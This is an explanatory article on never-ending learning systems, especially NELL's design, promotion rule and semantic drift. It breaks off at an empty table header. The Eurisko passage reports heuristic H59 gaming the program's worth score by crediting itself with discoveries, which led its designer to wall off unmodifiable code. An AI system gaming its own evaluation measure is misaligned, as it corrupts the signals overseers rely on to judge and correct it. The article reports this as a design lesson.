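# Never-ending learning systems: how they accumulate knowledge, and how reliable that knowledge is in open environments

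## What never-ending learning is, and why open environments call for it

A never-ending learner is a computer system that learns many kinds of things over years, mostly from its own experience, and uses what it has already learned to improve its later learning. The best-known example is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which a group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. NELL read web pages around the clock and had collected about 117 million statements about the world by July 2017.

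Interest in such systems comes largely from the difficulty of open environments, which are settings, such as the web or an ordinary street, that contain kinds of things, changes and failures the system's designers did not model. A system that stops learning when it is released has only what its designers foresaw, whereas one that keeps learning can in principle catch up with what they missed. But it can also learn something false, and because it learns from what it has already learned, one false statement can help produce others. The same difficulty now arises for neural networks that keep training after release and for language-model agents that save notes on past tasks for later use.

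### Ordinary machine learning

Most machine learning is much narrower than this, because it learns one function from one data set. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect a large number of emails and mark each one as spam or not spam. Each marked email is a training example, and the mark is its label. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that gives the right label even for emails outside the collection. A function that sorts inputs into classes is called a classifier. The developers test the classifier on emails they have held back, and if it does well enough, they install it and stop training.

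Labelling examples takes human time, and a system that has to learn thousands of functions cannot rely on people to supply all the labels. Semi-supervised learning reduces the labelling needed by combining a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Bootstrapping is a simple form of it. Suppose someone wants a list of cities and supplies two, Pittsburgh and Paris. A program finds that both names often follow the words "mayor of", adds other names that follow those words to the list, and then searches for further phrases that the names on the longer list share. Nobody checks the added names, and in the next round the program gives them the same weight as the original two.

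The usual measure of success is precision, the share of accepted statements that are true. If the program lists 200 names as cities and 180 of them are cities, its precision is 0.9. Cities missing from the list do not affect precision, so a program can keep its precision high by accepting very few statements. A never-ending learner cannot do this, because its knowledge is meant to keep growing.

### The formal definition

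NELL's designers defined a never-ending learning problem as a pair (L, C), where L is a set of learning tasks and C is a set of coupling constraints between their solutions.

Each learning task has three parts, written Lᵢ = ⟨Tᵢ, Pᵢ, Eᵢ⟩. The performance task Tᵢ = ⟨Xᵢ, Yᵢ⟩ fixes the inputs and outputs of the function that the system has to learn. The performance measure Pᵢ gives any such function a score, and the best function is the one with the highest score:

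fᵢ* = arg max Pᵢ(f), over all functions f from Xᵢ to Yᵢ.

Eᵢ is the type of experience the system learns from. For the spam filter, X is the set of possible emails, Y is the set of two labels (spam and not spam), P is the share of emails the filter sorts correctly, and E is the set of marked emails. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case with one task and no constraints.

A coupling constraint, such as "nothing is both a city and an emotion", relates the answers of two or more learned functions. Formally, it is a pair ⟨φₖ, Vₖ⟩, where Vₖ lists the tasks that the constraint concerns and φₖ returns a real number for how well their current solutions satisfy it. Because φₖ returns a number rather than yes or no, a system can tolerate a slight violation where the evidence for it is strong. A never-ending learning agent produces a sequence of solutions to all its tasks, and both the scores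 Pᵢ and the satisfaction of the constraints should rise over time.

The designers illustrated this with a mobile robot that has sensor readings S and possible actions A. One task is to learn a function f₁ from S to A that chooses an action in any given state. The score depends on how quickly f₁ brings the robot to a goal, and the experience comes from a person who steers it by remote control. Another task is to learn a function f₂ from S × A to S that predicts what state will follow a given action. The score is the accuracy of the predictions, and the experience comes from the robot's own wandering. The coupling constraint requires f₁ to choose actions that lead optimally to the goal according to the predictions of f₂.

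If the person always steered the robot down a long corridor, but the robot learned while wandering that a side door leads to the same room in fewer steps, the two functions conflict under the constraint. The robot can resolve the conflict without a new demonstration by changing f₁ to favour the door. Conversely, if the person drives the robot safely through a doorway where f₂ predicts a collision, there is good reason to revise f₂.

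Yet the constraint measures only agreement. Suppose f₂ wrongly predicts that the side door is always shut. The robot can satisfy the constraint perfectly by choosing the corridor every time, but then it never has the experience that would correct f₂, unless its wandering happens to take it to the door. The robot can compute φₖ everywhere, but it can compute Pᵢ, which measures success at the task itself, only where it has the right answer to compare with. A learner that runs for years with little help from people will therefore rely heavily on agreement among its own functions, so it matters a great deal whether those functions tend to make the same mistakes.

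For such problems, NELL's designers were interested in an agent that learns many related types of knowledge from varied experience, most of which it supplies itself. It learns in stages, with one skill making the next easier to learn. It can also examine its own performance and add new tasks, constraints and representations, so that it does not stop improving as it keeps running.

### Earlier attempts

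Plateaus had troubled this line of research since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called AM (Automated Mathematician) that started with 115 concepts of set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts how AM progressed from sets to numbers, multiplication and primes, then stalled after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

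Lenat later argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had worked well because its subject, elementary mathematics, happened to suit its method. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of Lisp code, and in elementary mathematics a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful definition. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same alterations no longer produced much of value. AM also still used the same heuristics, although its concepts had moved from sets to number theory.

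Eurisko, the successor, could therefore alter its own heuristics as well as its concepts. It designed the fleets with which Lenat won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again, under new rules, in 1982. But Lenat guided the program. According to Johnson, he ran it overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged the promising conjectures and weeded out mistakes. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%.

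The faults Lenat found suggest why the supervision mattered. Eurisko scored each heuristic's worth, up to 1000, by how useful it had been, and a new heuristic called H59 soon reached 999. All H59 did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. Since the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, they could have changed any ordinary safeguard too, so Lenat eventually walled off a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another machine-made heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics. Luckily, Eurisko chose that rule as one of the first to delete. H59 is more instructive for a builder because the error had got into the measure Eurisko used to decide what to keep.

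Eurisko used over a thousand hours of processor time on the Traveller fleets alone, but NELL's designers noted that Lenat never let it run for a sustained period, because he judged that it would soon reach a plateau. Lenat explained in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) that most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows, so a program that knows little learns slowly, and Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum in 1987, argues that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

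Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to supply that knowledge by hand. A knowledge base is a system's store of statements, and Cyc's was to contain what everybody knows but nobody bothers to write down, such as that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Lenat expected that once the knowledge base was large enough, Cyc would learn mostly on its own by reading, and he predicted that this transition would come around the end of 1994. By the time of his *CYC* (1995), his team had put in a person-century of work and written about a million axioms by hand, and he described the system as moving toward the transition. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that the breakthrough never came.

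Cyc's history counts against the idea that a large amount of hand-entered knowledge is enough for a system to start learning. It does not refute Lenat's weaker claim that a learner needs broad knowledge to cope with surprises. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report that people in the field still aim to build a comprehensive knowledge resource.

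Other researchers concentrated on carrying knowledge over from one problem to the next. In the 1980s, John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar, a general architecture for problem solving. Whenever Soar resolves an impasse, it stores a new rule so that it does not have to repeat the work. As far as NELL's designers knew, nobody had let Soar learn continuously for long.

Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued in *Lifelong Robot Learning* that a robot which faces many tasks over its lifetime can learn the regularities of its body and surroundings once and use them in every task. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, had already tried this on Xavier, a wheeled robot with sonar, a laser range finder and a camera. Xavier had to learn to drive to a marked object, either from scratch or with previously trained neural networks that predicted its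 next sensor readings after each action. These networks corresponded to f₂ in the robot example above. Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with the networks, compared with 24 without them. When the target moved between attempts, the figures were 25 with the networks and 35 without.

The saving is modest and based on seven experiments. It also doesn't count the effort of training the prediction networks, which eventually took 3,000 examples from some 700 episodes. Most of those examples were a by-product of other experiments with the robot, but training the networks is still worthwhile only if the robot goes on to use them for many tasks, as lifelong learning assumes.

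More important for reliability is how Thrun dealt with predictions that might be wrong. After every action Xavier compared the predicted sensor readings with the actual ones and recorded the error δ. The influence of the networks' advice at step t of an attempt was then multiplied by

ηₜ = (1 − δₜ/δmax) × (1 − δₜ₊₁/δmax) × … ,

with one factor for each remaining step before the last. If every prediction is perfect, the weight is 1. If three steps remain and each has an error of a tenth of the maximum, the weight falls to about 0.73, and a single prediction with the maximum error brings it to zero. This works because the next sensor reading always arrives and settles the matter. A program that reads the web has nothing comparable, since no later reading reliably settles whether a sentence it took for a fact was true. Thrun also froze the prediction networks while Xavier learned to steer, so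 that mistakes in steering had no way back into the predictions. In a never-ending learner that way back is open by design.

### Why take the risk?

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes the case for building systems that keep enlarging their knowledge. Thomas Dietterich distinguishes known unknowns, which a system represents as uncertain, from unknown unknowns, which are missing from its model altogether. For example, a medical diagnosis program that has a variable for a disease can compute the probability that a patient has it. If the patient has a disease for which the program has no variable, the program cannot compute that probability and will spread its confidence over the diseases in its model.

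Designers cannot avoid this by building a complete model. Nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed: a car needs fuel and a charged battery in order to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tail pipe. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. The ramification problem is its mirror image, that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. As a rough summary of learning theory he gives

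error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data,

so a model of everything would need an extremely large amount of data before it predicted anything well. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

Many methods handle known unknowns, and most of them amount to planning against an imaginary adversary who can change the model's numbers within a fixed limit. These methods don't protect against things the model leaves out. For those, Dietterich lists four approaches: detecting that the model has failed before acting on it, using models of cause and effect, keeping several methods side by side, and expanding the model.

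Keeping several methods is similar to coupling learning tasks. Dietterich cites SATzilla, a program that solves logical satisfiability problems by choosing among several solvers. On one benchmark it solved 92% of the problems within the time limit, while the best single solver managed 80%. But Dietterich points out that combinations of learned classifiers, unlike these solvers, cannot check whether their answers are correct. He wants variety in knowledge as well as in algorithms. An image-captioning system can correctly report that a cat is sitting on a chair, but it lacks the knowledge that the cat is keeping its owner off the chair, so it cannot predict that the cat will soon have to move. He argues that the more kinds of task a computer learns, the more aspects of a thing its knowledge will cover, and the more robust that knowledge will be.

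Expanding the model is the approach that leads most directly to never-ending learning, and Dietterich's examples of it include Cyc and NELL. He argues that a model of everything is out of reach, but that existing systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing". This is a good argument for a larger model, but designers could enlarge the model once and then release it. The case for a model that never stops growing also requires that designers cannot tell in advance which additions will matter, or that the environment will keep changing after release. Both are usually true in an open environment.

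This proposal is somewhat at odds with the formula above. A larger model needs more training data, and a never-ending learner gets much of its data by labelling examples itself, but the formula assumes that the labels are right. If the system has learned a wrong definition of "city", a million more examples labelled using that definition will not lower its error rate.

Dietterich warns that each addition to the model may introduce an error, which inference can then propagate, and the expanded model may end up less accurate and less useful than the original. Suppose 90% of the statements in a knowledge base are true, and the system applies a sound rule that combines two of them into a new one. If errors are independent, both premises are true in only 81% of cases. If the system combines such a conclusion with another stored statement, all the premises are true in about 73% of cases. Some conclusions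 will happen to be true despite a false premise. But errors in a system that learns from itself are unlikely to be independent, and one false statement may serve as a premise for thousands of conclusions.

Dietterich's remedy is to test the model continually. He observes that search engines can do this because people send them millions of queries a day, and the answers expose errors in the underlying knowledge base. Few other systems have so many people looking over their output, and a false statement that no user asks about may remain, and be used as a premise, for years. Dietterich ends with a hope he takes from Herbert Simon, that "on the average, and in the long run, more knowledge is better than less", but he offers no measurement for or against it. For a system whose new knowledge comes largely from its own earlier conclusions, Simon's maxim is a hypothesis, and anyone who builds or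 judges such a system has to ask what design would make it more reliable over the years, rather than less, as it adds to its knowledge in an open environment.

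## How to build the learning loop: the design of NELL

NELL learned in a loop. In each pass, several programs read the web and proposed statements, another program accepted some of them, and the reading programs then retrained on everything accepted so far. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes two tasks for every day NELL ran: to extract more facts from the web, and to learn to read better than the day before. Reading better meant extracting more information from the previous day's text, and doing so more accurately.

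NELL's design relied on the web repeating the same facts in different wordings. Many pages mention that Bill Gates founded Microsoft, so a program that can handle only the simplest wordings will still find the fact. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), a final report to the project's military funders, calls this macro-reading and contrasts it with micro-reading, the deep analysis of single sentences. Micro-reading can extract a fact that appears only once, but it must rely on that one mention. Because macro-reading compares mentions across hundreds of millions of pages, it can use crude methods, though it will miss most facts that few pages contain. The group chose macro-reading for NELL and later built a separate micro-reader, which uses NELL's knowledge base to choose between possible interpretations of a sentence.

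### What NELL started with

NELL's ontology is the list of categories and relations available for statements in its knowledge base. In the 2010 prototype it had 123 categories, such as cities, birds and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as teamPlaysSport, which links a team to a sport. Both categories and relations are called predicates. Carlson and colleagues supplied 10 to 15 correct examples, called seeds, for each predicate. They also gave each category five ready-made text patterns like "cities such as X", and each relation five false examples. They usually made the false examples by shuffling the true ones. For example, (Pirates, baseball) and (Lakers, basketball) yield the false pair (Pirates, basketball).

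NELL read from a stored copy of 500 million English web pages, containing two billion sentences, and from pages it found through search engines. The stored copy lets a program count how often any name occurs with any phrase across the collection, while searches reach pages outside it. By 2017 the copy had grown to 1.233 billion pages and Google allowed NELL 100,000 queries a day, according to *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018).

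The last input was occasional help from people. Carlson and colleagues planned on 10 to 15 minutes a day, and during the prototype's first 67 days people only vetted inference rules. From the hundredth iteration on, people checked the knowledge base every ten iterations and spent about five minutes on each predicate (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010, *Never Ending Learning*). The ontology had 182 predicates by then, so one round took some 15 hours, several times the planned amount. Anyone copying the design would need to allow for this extra time.

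A builder also has to decide whether to fix the ontology at the start or let it grow. A fixed ontology is easier to control, because every new predicate needs seeds and a declaration of how it relates to the others. A careless declaration weakens the checks. For example, the prototype's relation productType was supposed to link a product to the kind of thing it is. But its second argument could be any "item", and NELL recorded that Microsoft Office is a PC. Carlson and colleagues suspected that a narrower category would have let the type check exclude more of these errors.

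With a fixed ontology, however, a system eventually has little left to learn. NELL had extracted most actual country names within a few hundred iterations, but it kept looking for more. Mitchell and colleagues attribute part of its later growth to new predicates, which let it learn facts it could not previously express. The ontology grew from about 490 predicates in October 2010 to 754 by 2017. NELL proposed 62 of the relations, subject to a final check by hand, so people accounted for most of the expansion.

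### One iteration of the 2010 prototype

The prototype had four components, all of which worked from the same knowledge base but looked at different evidence.

The Coupled Pattern Learner (CPL) bootstraps from running text, like the program that started its list of cities from Pittsburgh and Paris. It used its current beliefs to learn the patterns "cup of aromatic X" for beverages and "op-ed page of X" for newspapers. It uses the relationships between predicates to discard patterns that are too general.

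The second reader, CSEAL, looks for lists and tables. It puts a few current beliefs into a search query, fetches 50 pages, and examines the page code around the names it already has. If several known birds appear between the same pair of tags on a photographer's page, the other entries between those tags are probably birds too. In each iteration, CSEAL made 5 queries for each category and 10 for each relation, a total of 1,165 queries and up to 58,250 pages.

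The Coupled Morphological Classifier (CMC) classifies names by their form alone. For each category it trains a logistic regression, which adds up weights for the features of a name and converts the sum into a probability. Ending in "peak" adds 1.791 to a name's score as a mountain, whereas having "mountain" as the first word (as in "mountain bike") subtracts 0.875. CMC classifies only candidates that other components have found, and only in categories with at least 100 beliefs to train on. In each iteration it passes at most 30 names per category, each with a probability of at least 0.75.

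The Rule Learner (RL) used the knowledge base as its input, not text. Every tenth iteration, it searched for regularities among the relations and wrote them as if-then rules with probabilities, such as "if an athlete is in the NBA, the athlete plays basketball" (0.95). A person then spent a few minutes approving or rejecting the new rules. Each run produced 66.5 new rules on average, and 92% were approved.

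The human check is useful despite the high pass rate, because a single bad rule can do a lot of damage. Mitchell and colleagues' 2010 slides list a rejected rule to the effect that every university is a team that plays basketball. The rule fitted 246 known cases and contradicted 124, and NELL could have applied it to another 3,063 cases where it didn't know the answer.

When the components had finished, a program called the Knowledge Integrator promoted some of their candidates to beliefs. In the next iteration, every component retrained on the enlarged knowledge base. CPL could now learn a new phrase from a city that CSEAL had found in a list, then use that phrase to find cities that were not in any list. The prototype completed 66 iterations in 67 days and promoted 242,453 beliefs, almost 10,000 of them in the first iteration and a few thousand in each later one. The precision of the new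 beliefs fell over the course of the run.

NELL uses several extraction components because a mistake is less likely when they agree, although a single extractor would have been simpler to maintain. If two components are each wrong about 10% of candidates and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same candidate only 1% of the time. Carlson and colleagues therefore looked for components with uncorrelated errors. More than half of the prototype's beliefs, about 139,000, rested on evidence from more than one component.

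An experiment in the 2010 slides gives some support to this choice. After ten iterations on 44 categories, text patterns alone had reached a precision of 41% and page structure alone 59%, while a system that coupled the two reached 90%. For 27 relations the figures were 69%, 91% and 95%, so page structure alone came close to the coupled system. The coupled system also enforced constraints between predicates, so the gains can't be credited entirely to the second extractor.

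### The promotion rule

Carlson and colleagues wrote the Integrator's rule by hand. It promoted a candidate if a single component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if more than one component proposed it with lower probabilities. CPL calculated its probability as

1 − 0.5^c,

where c is the number of accepted patterns that picked out the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875, which is still too low for promotion on CPL's evidence alone. A fourth pattern raises the figure to 0.9375, and the candidate becomes a belief. CSEAL used the same formula, but counted page templates instead of text patterns.

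This is the right formula if every pattern is wrong half the time and the patterns err independently, because then the probability that all c of them are wrong is 0.5^c. But patterns differ a great deal in quality. "Mayor of X" nearly always picks out a place with a mayor, whereas people live in Seattle and also live in denial. If the patterns have different reliabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the corresponding formula is

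1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_c).

Four patterns that are each right 20% of the time would then give only 0.59, but NELL's formula gives 0.9375. A single pattern that is right 95% of the time would deserve promotion by itself, but NELL's formula gives it only 0.5.

The assumption that patterns are independent is also doubtful. The 2010 slides list "heart filled with", "heart was filled with", "heart is filled with" and "heart full of" among the patterns NELL learned for emotions. A phrase that fits one of these will often fit the others, but the formula counts them as four separate pieces of evidence, which is enough for NELL to accept the phrase as an emotion.

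NELL could instead have estimated how reliable each pattern is. Carlson and colleagues mention earlier work on probabilistic models of extractors and on learned rankings, and thought such methods could be adapted to NELL. But estimating a pattern's reliability requires knowing which of its results are true. With a dozen seeds per category, NELL would have had to compare most results with its own beliefs, so a pattern that reproduced a common false belief would have gained weight. The constant 0.5 is crude, but errors in the knowledge base cannot change it.

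The rule also treats agreement between components oddly. One text pattern and one page template, at 0.5 each, are together enough for promotion, while three text patterns are not, even though the formula would give the first combination 0.75 and the second 0.875. This is defensible only if CPL and CSEAL are much less likely to share a mistake than two patterns within CPL are. The designers chose the components with that in mind, but the rule applies this assumption to every candidate.

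The Integrator also would not put a name into a category that excluded one of its existing categories, and it required both sides of a relation to be at least candidates for the right types. The prototype never demoted a belief, so the order of promotion mattered. For example, if the ontology declared fruits and companies mutually exclusive and NELL first accepted "apple" as a fruit, it could never accept Apple as a company, however many business pages it later read. Checking new beliefs against existing ones protects the knowledge base only to the extent that the existing ones are right, so such a rule also needs a way to demote beliefs.

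### Why not run the full algorithm?

NELL's loop approximates expectation maximization (EM), a standard method for learning from data with some labels missing. EM alternates between an E step, which uses the system's current functions to estimate the probability of every missing label, and an M step, which retrains the functions on those estimates. A name with a 60% probability of being a city counts as 0.6 of an example of a city in the retraining, and the next E step estimates its probability again.

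In NELL, the missing labels are the truth values of all the statements the ontology can express. Promotion by the Integrator acts as the E step of expectation-maximization, and retraining the components acts as the M step.

The full method was impractical because there were too many possible statements. In 2010 NELL had about 20 million noun phrases, which make 4 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. With 461 relations for each pair, that is nearly 2 × 10¹⁷ possible statements, in line with the 10¹⁷ that Mitchell and colleagues give. A computer that estimated a million of them per second would need over 3,000 years for one E step. The M step was not much more practical. According to the 2010 slides, it involved considering 50 million text contexts for each function and retraining 10 billion parameters.

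NELL therefore kept track only of the statements for which it had the best evidence. In the prototype, the Integrator could promote up to 250 instances of each predicate per iteration, but it rarely reached that limit. NELL assigns no probability to a statement that no component proposes, and uses no memory or time on it. The knowledge base can still grow to millions of beliefs, because each iteration reveals new candidates.

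The approximation loses two useful properties of EM. In EM, a doubtful label has only a fractional influence on training and can lose that influence in the next round, whereas the prototype treated a promoted belief as a settled example and never reconsidered it. EM also guarantees that no round will make the model fit the data worse. Nobody had proved anything comparable about NELL's loop, and Mitchell and colleagues' 2010 slides list its convergence as an open topic for doctoral theses.

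Like EM, NELL worked in batches, with all the components finishing before the Integrator promoted any candidate beliefs. Promoting each candidate as soon as it had enough evidence would have made new beliefs available immediately, which matters if people are waiting for answers. NELL's developers later added a form of reading on demand, in which NELL searches the web when its knowledge base cannot answer a query.

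Working in batches means that the Integrator has every component's proposals available when it decides, and that a mistake cannot influence the other components until the next iteration. Each iteration also leaves behind a complete state of the system. Mitchell and colleagues could later recreate NELL as it had been years before, using only the knowledge base of a given iteration and the web text to retrain it. In a system that learns from its own conclusions, these benefits are probably worth the delay, which was about a day per iteration in the prototype and averaged about two and a half days up to July 2017.

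### How the design grew

By 2017 NELL had 293 categories and 461 relations. It had more than 4,100 learning tasks, compared with 531 learned functions in the prototype. Much of the increase came from the larger ontology, and the rest from learning each predicate in more ways. NELL now learned at least five functions for each category, each using different evidence about a name, and four for each relation.

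NELL's prototype stored statements about strings of letters, so it could not distinguish Apple the company from apple the fruit. In an early change to the knowledge base, the group gave names and things separate entries and recorded which names can refer to which things.

NELL then had to learn when two names refer to the same thing. For each category, it trained one classifier on the spelling of the names and another on its beliefs about them. If "NYC" and "New York City" have the same mayor, they are probably the same city, but being in the same country is only weak evidence. In preliminary tests in 2010, 88% of the pairs that NELL classified as the same sports team were correct, but only 40% of the pairs it classified as the same city were. A wrong merger can create many false beliefs, because NELL then applies every belief about one thing to the other.

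The new structure also ended the use of the Rule Learner. *NELL2RDF* (Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues, 2018), which catalogues NELL's components, reports that the Rule Learner stopped running when NELL began to handle words with several meanings. The Path Ranking Algorithm (PRA) replaced it. PRA treats the knowledge base as a network of things connected by beliefs, and follows random walks through it to find chains of connections that predict a relation. In an example from Mitchell's *Never Ending Language Learning*, if one company competes with another, and the second belongs to an economic sector, then the first belongs to that sector too, with probability 0.9.

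PRA and its extensions eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of rules, compared with the 565 that RL produced in its first 120 iterations. This gives much wider coverage but makes it impractical for people to review every rule. A human reviewer had caught the rule about universities and basketball, but a reviewer who needs a few minutes for 66 rules would need hundreds of hours for 300,000. A system with that many rules has to rely on probabilities and on checks of its conclusions.

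Another addition, OpenEval, searches the web for evidence about a particular candidate. While CPL extracts what it finds in a stored collection, OpenEval starts from a statement, such as that a drug has a certain side effect. It then retrieves text that mentions both and compares the wording with that of known examples from the knowledge base. Its accuracy improves with more time. Active search is good for following up a doubtful candidate, but each check uses queries, and even 100,000 queries a day can cover only a small fraction of tens of millions of candidates. OpenEval also takes its training examples from NELL's own beliefs, so it is less independent of the other components than its fresh evidence might suggest.

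The Learned Embeddings module (LE) represents each name x as a list of numbers, or vector, vₓ, and each relation r as a square table of numbers, or matrix, Mᵣ. Its confidence that x stands in relation r to y depends on the product

vₓᵀ Mᵣ v_y.

During training, LE adjusts the numbers so that NELL's high-confidence beliefs score higher than false statements. Since NELL has recorded hardly any false statements, LE makes them by replacing the category in a belief with another, so that the new statement is not in the knowledge base. This is risky because the knowledge base is incomplete, and some of the supposedly false statements will be true ones that NELL has not yet found. Even so, LE put 88% of new noun phrases into the right category. It was less accurate for other relations, perhaps because it had fewer training examples.

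LE can generalize to names that share no pattern or list with the seeds, but it was the only component in the catalogue that did not record its evidence. For the others, NELL stored the iteration, time, confidence and source of each proposal. CPL recorded its text patterns, and SEAL, the improved successor of CSEAL, recorded the addresses of the pages. A person who doubts a belief from CPL can read the patterns to see what went wrong, but cannot inspect the evidence behind a score from LE. Keeping such records takes a lot of storage, but Carlson and colleagues made it a design principle from the start, and it is hard to see how anyone could trace an error through a thousand iterations without them.

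The published design also includes an image classifier, the Never Ending Image Learner (NEIL), which judges the pictures that a search engine returns for a name. It could provide independent evidence, since a misleading phrase in a text is unlikely to produce a misleading photograph. It only works for visible things, so it cannot help with musical genres. In practice, the group ran NEIL by hand outside the regular loop, and it does not appear in Giménez-García and colleagues' catalogue.

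Despite these additions, the loop still depended heavily on two of its original readers, SEAL and CPL. Bryan Kisiel, a member of the NELL team, wrote in *Data set with source page info* (April 2013) that most of NELL's evidence came from these two. The number of components in a design can therefore overstate how many of them provide evidence about a typical belief.

The Integrator changed less than the components did. In 2017 it still counted a belief as high-confidence if one module gave it a score of at least 0.9 or several modules proposed it independently. But it could now delete beliefs as well as add them, and it treated most constraints as penalties rather than prohibitions.

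NELL also checked each change only against its immediate neighbours. When it added a relation between two things, it checked that both had suitable types, but it did not use the new relation to update its confidence in those types in the same iteration. The consequences spread one step at a time over later iterations. The alternative is to estimate all the connected beliefs jointly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a better algorithm for this existed and hoped to adopt it. Local checks need much less computation, but while the consequences are still spreading, distant beliefs that contradict each other can continue to supply training examples to every component.

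Some parts of NELL could not learn. For instance, the procedure that picks out noun phrases in a sentence was fixed, so more reading could not improve it. The prototype had accepted "Proceedings" as a publication, most likely because it had cut a longer title short. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that as much of a never-ending learner as possible should be open to learning, since any fixed part may eventually limit the rest. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic H59 is a reason to make exceptions. A procedure for finding noun phrases is a good candidate for learning because people can test it separately on marked sentences. The rule that decides what counts as a belief is a much worse candidate, unless something outside the system checks the results.

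### When NELL stopped, and what remains

NELL began running continuously on 12 January 2010 and had completed 1,064 iterations by 10 July 2017. Carnegie Mellon's final report of October 2017 describes it as still operating. The university does not appear to have announced an end, but NELL probably stopped learning in late 2018 or early 2019, after about nine years. The latest facts on its home page date from September 2018, and those on its Twitter account from February 2019. The last two messages in *NELL*, the project's mailing list archive on Google Groups, are from users who asked in February and March 2019 why they could not reach the server.

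Much of what NELL learned is still available. Carnegie Mellon University has published the beliefs from iteration 1,115 and the candidates from iteration 1,110 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The listing there, *nell*, gives the size as between 100 million and a billion rows and the licence as unknown, which may matter to anyone who wants to build on the data. Giménez-García and colleagues converted slightly earlier versions, from iterations 1,075 and 1,070, into a standard format that includes the provenance of each statement.

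When a graduate student asked the mailing list where to find NELL's source code (Johannes, 2011, *NELL source code*), Kisiel answered that only NELL's knowledge was open and that the code was still close to a prototype. In August 2018 nearly all of the code was still in a private repository. Outsiders can study which statements NELL accepted and on what evidence, but they cannot rerun NELL's nine years of learning with a different promotion rule to find out how much the rule mattered.

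## How one mistake becomes many

NELL retrained on its own beliefs in every iteration, so one belief could lead to many others, and even a true belief could start a chain of errors. The prototype correctly classified cookies as baked goods. But "cookies" also means the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, and many web pages include instructions to check that cookies are enabled in the browser. Carlson and colleagues report that the pattern learner, CPL, therefore adopted "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods. This pattern led CPL to propose "persistent cookies", which are files that stay on the computer after the browser closes, as a baked good.

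One pattern was not enough to promote "persistent cookies" to a belief. But CMC, which classifies phrases by their form, had also trained on the phrases NELL listed as baked goods, and it gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies". Because two components now agreed, the Integrator accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

The two components used different evidence, the surrounding text and the name itself, but they made the same mistake because they had learned from the same belief. If two components each misjudge 10% of candidates, they will both misjudge 1% of candidates when their errors are independent, but 5% when one repeats half of the other's mistakes. A rule that no name may belong to two mutually exclusive categories stops some of these errors, but only if the system has already put the name in a category that excludes the wrong one.

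NELL's baked goods category later came to include items unrelated to food. Gizmodo's *Right Now a Computer Is Reading The Internet, Teaching Itself Language* (October 2010) reports that NELL classified "internet cookies" as baked goods and then added "computer files". People write about deleting both their internet cookies and their files, so a pattern that fits one phrase will fit the other. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL: The Computer that Learns* describes a "domino effect" of mistakes in the category.

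Researchers call it semantic drift when a bootstrapped category moves away from its seeds as wrong labels accumulate. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers once it includes Iris and Rose, which are both first names and flowers.

Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, call a belief that causes later errors a drifting point. Some drifting points are true but ambiguous, and others are false. For example, a chicken is an animal, but chicken is also a food. A program that knows chicken only as an animal may misread "common food from animals such as pork, beef, and chicken" and conclude that pork and beef are animals too. A false drifting point can come from a misreading, as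 when a program learns from "animals other than dogs such as cats" that a cat is a dog. It can also come from a mistake in the source, such as a sentence that lists New York among the countries someone has toured.

Li and colleagues keep ambiguous beliefs but check each sentence that those beliefs have helped to interpret. Deleting the beliefs would be a poor remedy, because the one about chicken, for example, also helps the program learn correctly that a duck is an animal.

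The damage from one mistake depends on how many others it causes. Suppose each false belief leads, on average, to r further false beliefs. If r is below 1, an initial error eventually produces an average of 1/(1 − r) false beliefs, including itself, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, only the supply of text limits the expected total. A builder can therefore tolerate some mistakes if few of them lead to others. NELL's prototype was vulnerable because it never demoted a belief, so a false one could cause more errors in the components in every iteration. Dietterich's warning about errors that spread through inference thus also applies to retraining, and the same feedback can arise when a neural network trains on its own output.

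### How quickly precision fell

To see how accurate the prototype's 242,453 beliefs were, Carlson and colleagues divided its 66 iterations into three equal periods and drew 100 beliefs at random from each. Several people judged the beliefs and discussed any disagreements. They were fairly lenient, accepting facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, and names with a stray adjective, such as "today's Chicago Tribune".

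| Iterations | New beliefs | Precision in sample | Margin of error (95%) | Estimated false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
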